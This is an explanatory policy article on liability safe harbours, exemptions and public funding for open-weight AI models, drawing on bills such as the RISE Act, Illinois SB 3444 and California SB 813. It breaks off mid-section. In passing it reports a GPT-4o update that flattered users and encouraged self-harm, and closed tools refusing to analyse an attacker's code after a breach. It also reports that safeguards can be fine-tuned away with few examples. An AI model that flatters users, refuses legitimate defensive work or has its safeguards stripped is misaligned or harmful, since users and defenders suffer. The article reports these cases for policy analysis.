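# Safe harbours, non-commercial exemptions and public funding as policy tools for open-source AI

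## What are the three tools, and why might open-source AI need them?

Open-source AI is artificial intelligence that its makers let other people download, run, change and pass on. Many of the duties governments have written for AI makers better suit businesses that keep their models on their own computers and sell access to them. Policymakers and researchers have proposed three tools to address this mismatch. A safe harbour protects a party from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions. An exemption takes a person, project or product outside some or all of a law's duties, often because the project is non-commercial or its licence is open. Public funding pays for safety research on open models that no company would fund by itself.

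### What "open" covers

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its maker withholds other components or restricts its use. Meta's Llama 4 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, places such models partway along a scale from closed to open. At the closed end, the public cannot use the model at all. The next models on the scale are available through an app or through an API, an interface that lets people send requests from their own software. Models with downloadable weights are more open still, and at the open end, the weights, training data and code are all available with no restrictions on use.

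People commonly call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets a stricter test in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The maker's terms must let anyone use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it and share it. The maker must also publish the complete code that trains and runs the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" one. A maker who cannot share some of the data may instead describe it in full, including where it came from and how they selected and labelled it. Llama fails this test because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and publishes the code for running the model but not the code for training it. Most publicly released models fall short in a similar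 way. A statute that uses the term "open source" without defining it could therefore cover nearly every downloadable model or hardly any.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, and it costs far less than training one from scratch. People use it to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking. Anyone who fine-tunes a published model or builds a product on it is a downstream developer. They can publish their work, and somebody in another country can change it again, so there may be many developers between the original maker and the final user.

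### Duties written for a host

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If gpt-oss-120b had had the same fault, OpenAI could have taken down its page and published a better version, but it could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded. Taking a model down does deter casual misusers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, but a determined person will find a rehosted copy. A publisher of open weights can therefore only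 partly comply with a legal duty to recall a dangerous model, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers can comply quickly.

Monitoring has the same problem. A host handles every request on its own machines, so it can check who its customers are, look for signs of abuse and close accounts. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, distinguished three places where a published model might run: the user's own computer, a rented cloud server, or a commercial service that specialises in hosting open models. By default, the developer cannot see how the model is used in any of them. The specialised service knows which model it is running and could cooperate with the developer. Regulators can also contact that service, whereas a model on a private computer has no such intermediary.

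Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and a person with the weights can leave them switched off. Others come from training the model to refuse. Researchers have tried to make trained-in protections harder to remove, but a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites work that reversed those techniques by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and they name modified open image models as the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens the refusals by accident.

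None of this makes closed models safe. Users trick them into breaking their rules, and customers can weaken the safeguards when a company sells fine-tuning as a service. Also, not everyone has the means to misuse the largest open models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that running and fine-tuning those models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the risk among frontier models, the most capable of the day.

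An open model may also have no formal organisation behind it. EleutherAI, which has published several widely used open models, started in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server. A volunteer who contributes a dataset or a bug fix to such a project has no compliance department and no revenue to pay for one. Kapoor and colleagues found no settled norms about which safety tasks fall to an open model's developer and which to its users, so a law that puts a duty on "the provider" may apply to someone who never thought of themselves as one.

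Most of the steps a publisher can take come before release: testing the model, documenting it, filtering the training data, and trying to fine-tune it for harm to see what happens. Duties that assume the publisher still controls the model after release are poorly suited to open-source AI.

### Marginal risk

Whether the poor fit matters depends on the marginal risk of open release, which is the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible with other models and tools. For example, a language model adds little marginal risk by giving accurate facts about a dangerous virus if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

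Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step procedure. The analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, establishes how much of that harm occurs without open models, and lists existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence that open models add to the risk, judges how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven existing studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The risks might still have been real, but those six studies could not show that open models had increased them.

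The researchers also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws to attack, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same ones, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop had existed for decades, but an open image model could be fine-tuned to depict a chosen person and run on a laptop, and there were documented victims.

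The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and shouldn't be applied to 2026. By this summer Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was reserving early access to its cybersecurity models for vetted organisations, which used them to find and fix flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. The procedure is still valid even though its examples have dated, but analysts have to repeat it for each generation of models.

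Choosing a baseline is a harder problem. The added risk of a new model looks large compared with a search engine, smaller compared with the best closed model, and smaller still compared with last month's open release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use marginal risk inconsistently, with no shared baseline, and warns of a "boiling frog" effect when each compares itself with its rivals' latest models. If every release raises the chance of some kind of attack by 5 per cent over the one before, each increase looks tolerable, but after fourteen releases the chance has nearly doubled. A regulator who adopts marginal risk as a test therefore needs to fix the baseline, or at least monitor the total risk.

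People draw opposite conclusions from these facts. One camp argues for lighter rules on the grounds that a publisher cannot perform duties that assume control over the model, that similar capabilities are available elsewhere, and that open models benefit many people who never pay for them. The other camp argues that if nobody can recall a model, harm can only be prevented before release, so an open model needs more testing than a closed one. Closed-model companies hold this second view, but so does Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, in which they conclude that open releases need more conservative triggers, meaning that the warning level at which a developer stops to examine a dangerous capability should be lower than for a closed model. They also say that the benefits of open release are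 substantial, and they left loss of control over AI out of their list of risks because they lacked substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

The two camps disagree mostly about frontier models. They are closer on models that cannot do much damage, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate.

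### A developer decides whether to publish

The three tools affect different parts of the decision to publish a model. Suppose a university laboratory has trained a model and expects publication to bring it $200,000 worth of reputation and improvements from others. Complying with a new AI law would cost $120,000 in paperwork and audits. The laboratory also sees a 1 per cent chance that someone will misuse the model and a court will order the laboratory to pay $10 million, an expected cost of $100,000. The costs total $220,000, which is more than the benefit, so it doesn't publish. These figures are invented to show how each tool could change the decision.

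A safe harbour reduces the expected liability. Suppose the law shields publishers who run certain tests and publish the results, that meeting these conditions costs $20,000, and that the shield cuts the chance of the judgment to 0.2 per cent. An exemption reduces the cost of compliance. In this example, it removes $90,000 of the paperwork cost without changing the liability.

| Situation | Compliance | Expected liability | Meeting conditions | Total | Decision |
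|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties | $120,000 | $100,000 | none | $220,000 | withhold |
| Safe harbour | $120,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $160,000 | publish |
| Exemption | $30,000 | $100,000 | none | $130,000 | publish |
| No AI law at all | none | $100,000 | none | $100,000 | publish |

Public funding addresses harm to others that a laboratory doesn't count among its own costs. A more thorough test might cost $80,000 and spare strangers $500,000 of expected harm, but lower the laboratory's own expected liability by only $30,000. The laboratory would not run it, and no competitor would either, because whoever develops a good test cannot charge for most of its benefits. A grant could pay for the test. Public funding can also keep a safe harbour working. If the law required the $80,000 test for protection instead of the cheaper ones, the laboratory's total cost would return to $220,000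 and it would withhold the model again, unless somebody else paid for the test.

None of the three tools is the same as deregulation, as the last row of the table shows. With no AI law, the laboratory still faces uncertain liability under ordinary negligence law, and nothing rewards it for testing. A safe harbour offers protection from liability in return for steps such as testing, so it is useful only where some liability exists. American legislators have drafted liability bills on this pattern. An exemption needs a law that still binds everyone else, and it usually leaves some duties in place, as the European Union's AI Act does for open models. It also needs a boundary, and people outside it will try to qualify. Public funding can exist without any regulation, but it requires a decision to spend money, and leaving developers alone would not produce the same research.

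Encouraging the laboratory to publish its model helps society only if the model does other people more good than harm. Neither the laboratory's private costs nor marginal risk alone can establish that. Kapoor and colleagues state that their procedure cannot weigh benefits against risks or count what the world loses when a developer keeps a useful model private.

### The open letter of July 2026

These arguments intensified in the United States in the summer of 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Officials in the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open models. They also accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised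 the possibility of sanctions.

Twenty-five companies and organisations replied on Friday 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Besides Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, the signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a position against open-model advocates. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend. The final list, in Microsoft's later copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 270 names, including Amazon and EleutherAI but not Anthropic.

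The signatories argue that open weights spread access to AI, keep markets competitive and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength that they can inspect and adapt. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also want the law to treat distillation as a normal technique and to pursue only its unlawful uses. The first two requests amount to public funding, though only a small part of the money would go to safety. The request to avoid premature restrictions resembles an exemption with no conditions attached, and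 the signatories do not ask for a safe harbour.

Anthropic published its answer on 27 July, over the name of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A ban on their use by American businesses would in his view protect companies like his from competition and do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition. He rejected two of their claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine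 takes years. He proposed three measures instead:

- tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China;
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

He also welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models from the testing entirely, such as those from startups and universities.

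Critics first questioned Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that the company would not stop "until they kneecap open source". Bill Gurley, an investor at Benchmark, attributed its reluctance to commercial strategy. The Next Web pointed out that when the US government ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, the company objected that similar capabilities were widely available from others. That is a marginal-risk argument, close to the one the letter's signatories made six weeks later. Anthropic could reply that it wanted to keep selling a model it could still switch off, which is different from publishing one. Motive is a poor guide here anyway, because companies that favour open models may also have commercial motives. Nvidia sells the chips the models run on, and The Decoder dismissed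 Microsoft's enthusiasm as an attempt to win cloud customers.

The fuller reply came from a writer at Techdirt (2026), who made three points. The first was that if testing catches dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, cracking down on distillation adds nothing to safety and only holds back cheaper rivals. That argument holds for misuse. But Amodei's main argument for the crackdown is that distillation helps an authoritarian state catch up with the United States, and testing would not address that.

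The same writer compared closed models to "security by obscurity" and argued from the history of open-source software, where bugs have been fixed faster when more people could read the code. The comparison works for honest users but less well for misuse, because a fix to a published model reaches only the people who install it, and an attacker will keep the old copy. The letter does have support from one incident, which involved the kind of defence its signatories had in mind. After a breach at Hugging Face this summer, American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did the forensic review of more than 17,000 actions.

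The objection to mandatory testing is the strongest of the three. Compliance can turn into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford, so a safety rule ends up shielding them from competition. Exempting less capable models would address much of that objection, depending on where the threshold is set, but it wouldn't help a small developer whose model is just above it. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed Anthropic's proposals, found the cybersecurity concerns credible but doubted that restricting access would stop sophisticated actors. It recommended regulating by capability and enforceable controls instead of by openness alone.

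The lobbying has continued since. On 2 December 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance was making the same case to lawmakers, with lower costs among its main arguments.

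## How would a liability safe harbour work for someone who publishes a model?

By the time of the July 2026 letter, legislators in Congress, California and Illinois had each drafted a safe harbour for AI developers. The drafts have little in common beyond the name. A safe harbour's value to a developer depends on whom it covers, which claims it blocks, what the developer must do to qualify, who checks, and what makes the protection lapse. These parts are easiest to see in a safe harbour with a long record, such as the one in American copyright law.

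### The copyright precedent

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, protects online services from liability for what their users copy. Its best-known part shields websites that host uploads from claims for money, though a court can still order a site to remove a file or close an account. To qualify, the site must name an agent to receive complaints, take a file down promptly when a copyright owner sends a proper notice, and close the accounts of repeat infringers. It loses protection if it knew about a pirated file and left it up, or if it profited directly from infringement it could have controlled.

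A judge checks whether a site has met the conditions only when somebody sues. In 2018, for example, a federal appeals court held that Cox, an internet provider, had lost its protection because it reconnected customers it had cut off for repeated infringement. A site that loses protection is not automatically liable, because the copyright owner still has to prove the case.

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, draws on interviews and surveys of online services and copyright owners. It also examines a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from more than 108 million made over six months, nearly all to Google's search engine. About one request in 25 pointed to material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work. More than a quarter raised some doubt about their validity, for instance because the notice was too vague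 or the use might have been lawful. Services told the researchers that they often removed material despite such doubts, because leaving it up put their protection at risk. They also said that users rarely sent the counter-notice that gets a file restored. Smaller services described the harbour as essential to staying in business.

Most of those requests were automated notices to one search engine, so the error rate could be quite different on a site that hosts models. But the incentive behind the errors would be similar, because a site such as Hugging Face risks a lawsuit if it ignores a complaint and loses very little if it wrongly removes a volunteer's model.

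Section 512's rule for hosts works badly for the developers who publish on them. Takedown is a sensible condition for a host but not for a developer, who cannot recall downloaded weights. Section 512 also leaves the copyright owner free to sue the person who uploaded the file. If the person who misuses an open model is anonymous, abroad or penniless, a safe harbour for the developer leaves the victim with nobody they can realistically sue.

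### Immunity, defence or evidence

A safe harbour protects a defendant only if they meet its conditions, whereas blanket immunity blocks a claim whatever the defendant did. Section 230 of the Communications Act, enacted in 1996, comes close to blanket immunity for websites, which are not liable for most of what their users post, whether or not they try to police it.

An affirmative defence is a procedural device that lets a defendant win even after the victim has made out a case, but the defendant must prove some further fact. Defendants often invoke safe harbours this way, including section 512. But an affirmative defence can also rest on something as open-ended as "we acted reasonably", which nobody can be sure of before a trial. A safe harbour is attractive because a developer can know on the day of release whether it qualifies.

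A weaker form of safe harbour is a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes that the developer took care until the victim produces evidence to the contrary. An even weaker form treats compliance as evidence of care, which the court weighs along with the other evidence. The choice matters most to developers without much money, such as volunteers. Unlike a company, they can't afford two years of litigation even if they would win at trial, so they need a judge to dismiss the case at the start.

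### Protection in return for documents

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, is a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis that would give AI developers immunity in return for disclosure. It covers errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both current. The model card describes the training data, tests, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour: its hidden system prompt, any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance given to people who rated its answers. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also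 tell professionals about known limitations and failures.

No agency checks the documents, so their adequacy would come up only in a lawsuit. The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer also has 30 days to update the documents after deploying a new version or discovering a serious new failure, and loses protection if a late update causes harm. This duty suits open release unusually well, because a publisher can correct a web page even when it cannot recall the weights. However, the 30 days for a new failure start only when the developer discovers it, so a developer can avoid having to report new failures by not looking for them.

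Suppose four unpaid volunteers fine-tune a published model to write up doctors' notes and post the result for free. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who modifies an AI product, so they could qualify for the safe harbour, and writing the required documents would take time but little money. Two conditions could still disqualify them. Their model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", and it is unclear whether a volunteer's peers are other volunteers or OpenAI. They must also publish a specification that includes guidance used in the model's original training, which they have never seen. Lummis could solve the second problem by asking each developer to publish only the instructions it wrote or holds.

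Even then, the harbour would cover only a small part of their risk. A patient could still sue the doctor, who has professional duties and usually insurance, so the bill reasonably addresses the problem of victims with nobody to sue. It does so by excluding most of what worries people about open models. If a criminal used the volunteers' model for fraud, the immunity would not apply, because no professional would be serving a client. Lummis proposed a start date of 1 December 2025, but Congress had not passed the bill by then. If it is still pending when the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse.

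The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as SB 3444, also offered protection in exchange for documents, but it covered disasters rather than professional mistakes. It would have shielded developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million worth of computing, from liability for "critical harms". A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to be caused by either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human involvement, that would be a crime if a person did it.

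To qualify for the shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a summary of the test results. It also must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, but the bill set no minimum for any of them. A company that published weak tests and ran them would qualify as long as a court did not find it reckless. A developer could skip the documents if it foresaw no material difference in capability or risk from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by signing up to the European Union's code of practice or to an agreement giving a federal agency access for testing.

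Large open-weight developers could have met these conditions. The duty to explain how they would monitor for harm applied only "to the extent that the frontier model is deployed by the developer", and the security rules covered only weights they had not released. The four volunteers could not have qualified, because the bill protected only those who had trained a frontier model. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, however, could have escaped liability for a negligent release that killed 100 people, though it would have stayed liable if 99 people had died and property damage had been under $1 billion.

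OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. Its spokesperson praised the bill's focus on serious harm from the most advanced systems (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). Anthropic opposed it, and its representative told Fortune (2026) that transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The state Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, the day of the bill's last deadline (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

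OpenAI's position then shifted, at least in emphasis, in June, when it published a plan for federal legislation which stated that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors". The two positions are compatible if "blanket" means unconditional, since SB 3444 had conditions. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, called the phrase a stance rather than a standard, because OpenAI had not said whether compliance would make a company immune or merely give it evidence that it took care.

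Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, that summer. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires yearly outside audits, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The law includes a provision that lawyers call a safe harbour, but it doesn't protect developers from victims' lawsuits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the provision lets developers comply through a designated equivalent, so they don't have to do the same paperwork twice.

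### Protection in return for an inspection

Under the version of California's SB 813 that state senator Jerry McNerney put forward in March 2025, the attorney general would have designated private panels, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications. If a model was certified when the harm occurred, that would have been an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct.

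*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, pointed out that the defence protected all users of a certified product as well as its developer. In its example, a company runs a fleet of self-driving cars on certified software, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and the family can sue neither the company nor the developer. The analysis added that such companies would have a reason not to investigate, because their misconduct would not be intentional if they did not know about the problems.

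McNerney agreed in April 2025 to weaken the defence to a rebuttable presumption of due care, for developers only. The bill stalled in another committee the following month. In January 2026, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) described a rewritten version that no longer included legal protection. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the scheme now lacked "clear incentives" to take part.

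Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to have an audit. If a developer has had one to a recognised standard and somebody later sues, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In eighteen months, the protection in the bill had weakened from an affirmative defence to a presumption, and then to evidence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has until the start of 2028 to set rules for choosing auditors.

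The original design would have been difficult for open projects. Certification depended on reporting incidents and fixing problems after release, but volunteers cannot see most of what happens to their model. A panel could also withdraw a certificate, and protection applied only if the certificate was held at the time of the injury. A developer could therefore have lost its defence years after release, while other people were still running old copies of the model.

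The enacted version requires less and offers less in return. Volunteers could commission an audit, and might get one cheaply because universities and non-profits can act as auditors. But auditors can charge market rates, and the state provides no money for people who can't pay. Auditors may also be scarce. Four business associations described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

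The idea of offering protection in return for certification has survived its removal from SB 813. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the bill, told Axios' *Bill spotlight* in October 2025 that it expected similar bills in two other states soon, with more to follow.

### What a harbour does to the decision to release

Invented figures can illustrate the difference between a good safe harbour and a bad one. Suppose a model might cause $100 million of harm. The chance of this is 2 per cent if the developer releases it without special care and 1 per cent if the developer spends $0.4 million on care. The developer gains $1 million from release. Society, including the developer, gains $5 million before subtracting the cost of care and the expected harm.

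Spending $0.4 million on care is worthwhile because it prevents $1 million of expected harm. Releasing the model with care leaves society $3.6 million better off, which is the $5 million benefit minus $0.4 million for care and $1 million for the remaining harm.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm its model causes, however careful it was. It expects to lose $0.4 million overall if it takes care and $1 million if it doesn't, so it withholds the model. Under blanket immunity, it releases the model and spends nothing on care. The table compares these rules with two safe harbours, assuming that a developer outside the harbour is strictly liable. One harbour requires the $0.4 million of care, and the other requires $0.1 million of paperwork that doesn't reduce risk. The last column repeats the calculation for a less useful model that brings society only $1.2 million.

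| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's net gain | Society's net gain if the model is worth $5m | Society's net gain if it is worth $1.2m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | withholds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blanket immunity | releases without care | $1.0m | $3.0m | −$0.8m |
| Harbour for care | releases with care | $0.6m | $3.6m | −$0.2m |
| Harbour for paperwork | releases without care | $0.9m | $2.9m | −$0.9m |

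For the more useful model, the safe harbour that requires care gives the best result. The one that requires only paperwork does slightly worse than blanket immunity, because the developer is just as careless and also spends money on forms. SB 3444 could have worked either way, depending on what a company chose to put in its protocol.

Even under the harbour for care, releasing the less useful model costs society $0.2 million. The developer still releases it because its own costs and benefits have not changed. A harbour removes the cost of harm from the developer's calculation whether or not the model is worth that cost to anyone else. Strict liability leads to the right decision here but the wrong one for the more useful model.

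LawAI, a legal research institute, has defended strict liability by arguing that companies overproduce anything whose costs fall on other people. By the same reasoning, they underproduce anything whose benefits go to other people. A company that sells access to a model can charge for much of its value, while someone who gives the weights away captures much less, so strict liability will stop more worthwhile open releases than closed ones. A government could correct this without a harbour by keeping strict liability and paying the developer slightly more than $0.4 million to release with care. Society would gain the same $3.6 million, and the victims would have a claim. But officials would need to know which models were worth paying for.

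Ordinary negligence law should give the same result as the harbour for care, because a careful developer owes nothing under it. The Consumer Attorneys of California made a related point in opposing SB 813, arguing that courts already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. The results differ when courts make mistakes. If a court would wrongly blame a careful developer half the time, the developer's expected liability is $0.5 million and release still leaves it $0.1 million ahead. Release stops being worthwhile once the error rate passes 60 per cent, or sooner if the developer has to pay its own lawyers or fears bankruptcy. A harbour for care is therefore most useful where courts are unpredictable, as they plausibly are for a new technology with few decided cases.

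This example assumes that the developer could pay $100 million. A writer at Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that no AI firm is likely to be able to cover the worst disasters, and calls this the judgment-proof problem. A developer with only $10 million to lose expects to pay $0.2 million if it is careless and $0.1 million if it is careful. Being careful costs $0.4 million and saves only $0.1 million, so under strict liability the developer releases the model without care.

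The safe harbour for taking care would not persuade this developer either, because being careless outside it costs less than qualifying. With these figures, a developer will choose the harbour only if it has more than $20 million to lose. Under strict liability, taking care saves it money only if it has more than $40 million to lose. The four volunteers have far less. Fear of losing their homes might stop them publishing at all, but neither rule gives them a financial reason to spend $0.4 million on testing.

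### Victims, drafters and old standards

Even a safe harbour that works perfectly leaves some victims without compensation. In the example, the careful developer's model still has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm. If it does, the victims must bear the loss or find someone else to sue. The California analysts objected to immunity largely for this reason.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims could sue without proving negligence or a defect. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published it in July as a model bill for state legislatures. A catastrophe would mean at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, which overlaps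 heavily with SB 3444's definition of critical harms. The suggested compute threshold, 10^26 operations, is the same as SB 3444's. If a weapons attack killed 100 people, the same company could therefore have been immune under SB 3444 but fully liable under the institute's bill.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI development to blasting or storing explosives, where courts have long applied strict liability because care cannot remove the danger. It adds that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is held inside the developer's laboratory. This second argument is weaker for open models, since anyone can examine the weights, but the training data and internal test results may still be secret.

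The model bill makes a publisher of frontier weights liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over five years, including those involving modified versions. It exempts universities, hosts, users and downstream developers who are not frontier developers. The four volunteers would be in much the same position as under SB 3444, and ordinary negligence law would still apply to them.

Strict liability compensates victims if the developer has the money, but it also discourages developers from releasing useful models. The institute's bill would hold developers liable even if they took every available precaution. A compromise would keep the harbour and pay victims from a common fund. The United States has done this for vaccines since the 1980s, using a tax on each dose to pay for injuries. Free downloads of open models involve no sale to tax, so the money would have to come from general taxation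 or from companies that earn money by running the models.

Critics also worry about who writes the conditions. Under the RISE Act, the practice of "industry peers" sets the standard for a model card, so the legal standard would fall if every company disclosed less. The California analysts expected certification panels to lower their standards as they competed for customers, and noted that Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, hoped to become a panel itself.

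Excluding industry also has drawbacks. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that panels without company experts would miss how safety measures work at scale. Khan, discussing federal testing, proposes letting companies contribute while a public body publishes the methods, has others validate them and makes the final decisions. SB 813 as enacted partly follows this approach. A state agency sets the criteria for auditors, auditors may not accept fees that depend on their findings, and the working groups must include safety experts as well as engineers from competing companies. But the law does not reserve a place for open-source projects, and experts from companies that host their own models could easily agree on conditions, such as continuous monitoring, that a publisher of weights cannot meet.

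Conditions also go out of date. Suppose new attacks make the $0.4 million of care in the example useless, so that the chance of harm returns to 2 per cent, but the law still requires the spending. Society's gain from the more useful model falls to $2.6 million, less than under blanket immunity, and the developer is still protected. To address this, the original SB 813 made each panel's designation expire after three years and let the attorney general revoke it earlier if new technology made the panel's methods obsolete. The enacted version requires the agency to review its criteria regularly.

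Updating the standard raises a problem specific to open weights, because a publisher cannot change copies it has already released. Legislators must decide which date counts. If a publisher has to meet the standard in force when the harm occurs, it can lose protection over those copies. But if it only has to meet the standard at release, a model with outdated safeguards stays protected for as long as people use it. Legislators could divide the duties by what a publisher still controls. Testing and safeguards would have to meet the standard on the day of release, while warnings and documentation would have to stay current afterwards. The RISE Act's 30-day rule already covers the duty to keep documents current. Legislators would also need to set when that duty ends for volunteers who stop maintaining a project.

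## Should a publisher answer for what others do with its model?

A safe harbour is worth having only if the publisher would otherwise be liable, which is far from certain once somebody else has changed the model. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model trained to refuse requests for help with hacking. A stranger fine-tunes a copy on a few hundred examples until it stops refusing, and posts the result under a false name. A third person uses this version to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital postpones an operation, and the patient is permanently injured. The attacker committed a crime and the stranger made it easier, but the patient's lawyers may be able to find only the laboratory.

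### Linking the injury to the publisher

To win a negligence case in an American court, the patient would have to show that the developer was careless and that the injury would not have happened without that carelessness. Proving the second point requires evidence of which model the attacker used, but the developer has no record of how a copy is used on a private computer. The attacker may also have merged the weights of several models.

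Even when the evidence is good, the laboratory can argue that the attacker would have downloaded a rival's model and done the same damage. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to a single injury, and it gets stronger as comparable models accumulate. If ten laboratories publish equally capable models, each can point to the other nine, and a court that accepted the argument from all of them would never find that any of them had caused an injury.

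The patient must also show proximate cause, meaning that the injury was closely enough connected to the laboratory's conduct. Another person's deliberate crime often breaks that connection. But the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute, makes an exception when the danger of that very crime is what made the conduct careless. A laboratory might fall within this exception if it published its model despite evidence that people would use it to attack hospitals.

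Product liability law also lets a victim sue over a defect without proving carelessness. Under the traditional American rule, however, strict liability applies only to commercial sellers, and only for products that reach the user without substantial change. A model that was released for free and then retrained by someone else may meet neither condition. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says in a second model bill, on product liability, that existing rules were written for tangible goods and have produced "inconsistent results" for software and AI.

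Victims in Europe face similar difficulties. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases, but it later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system.

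### Four possible rules

Legislators could make the publisher liable for everything others do with its model. This would be simple for victims, but the publisher would be responsible for faults that other people introduced, and it could only be sure of avoiding liability by not publishing at all.

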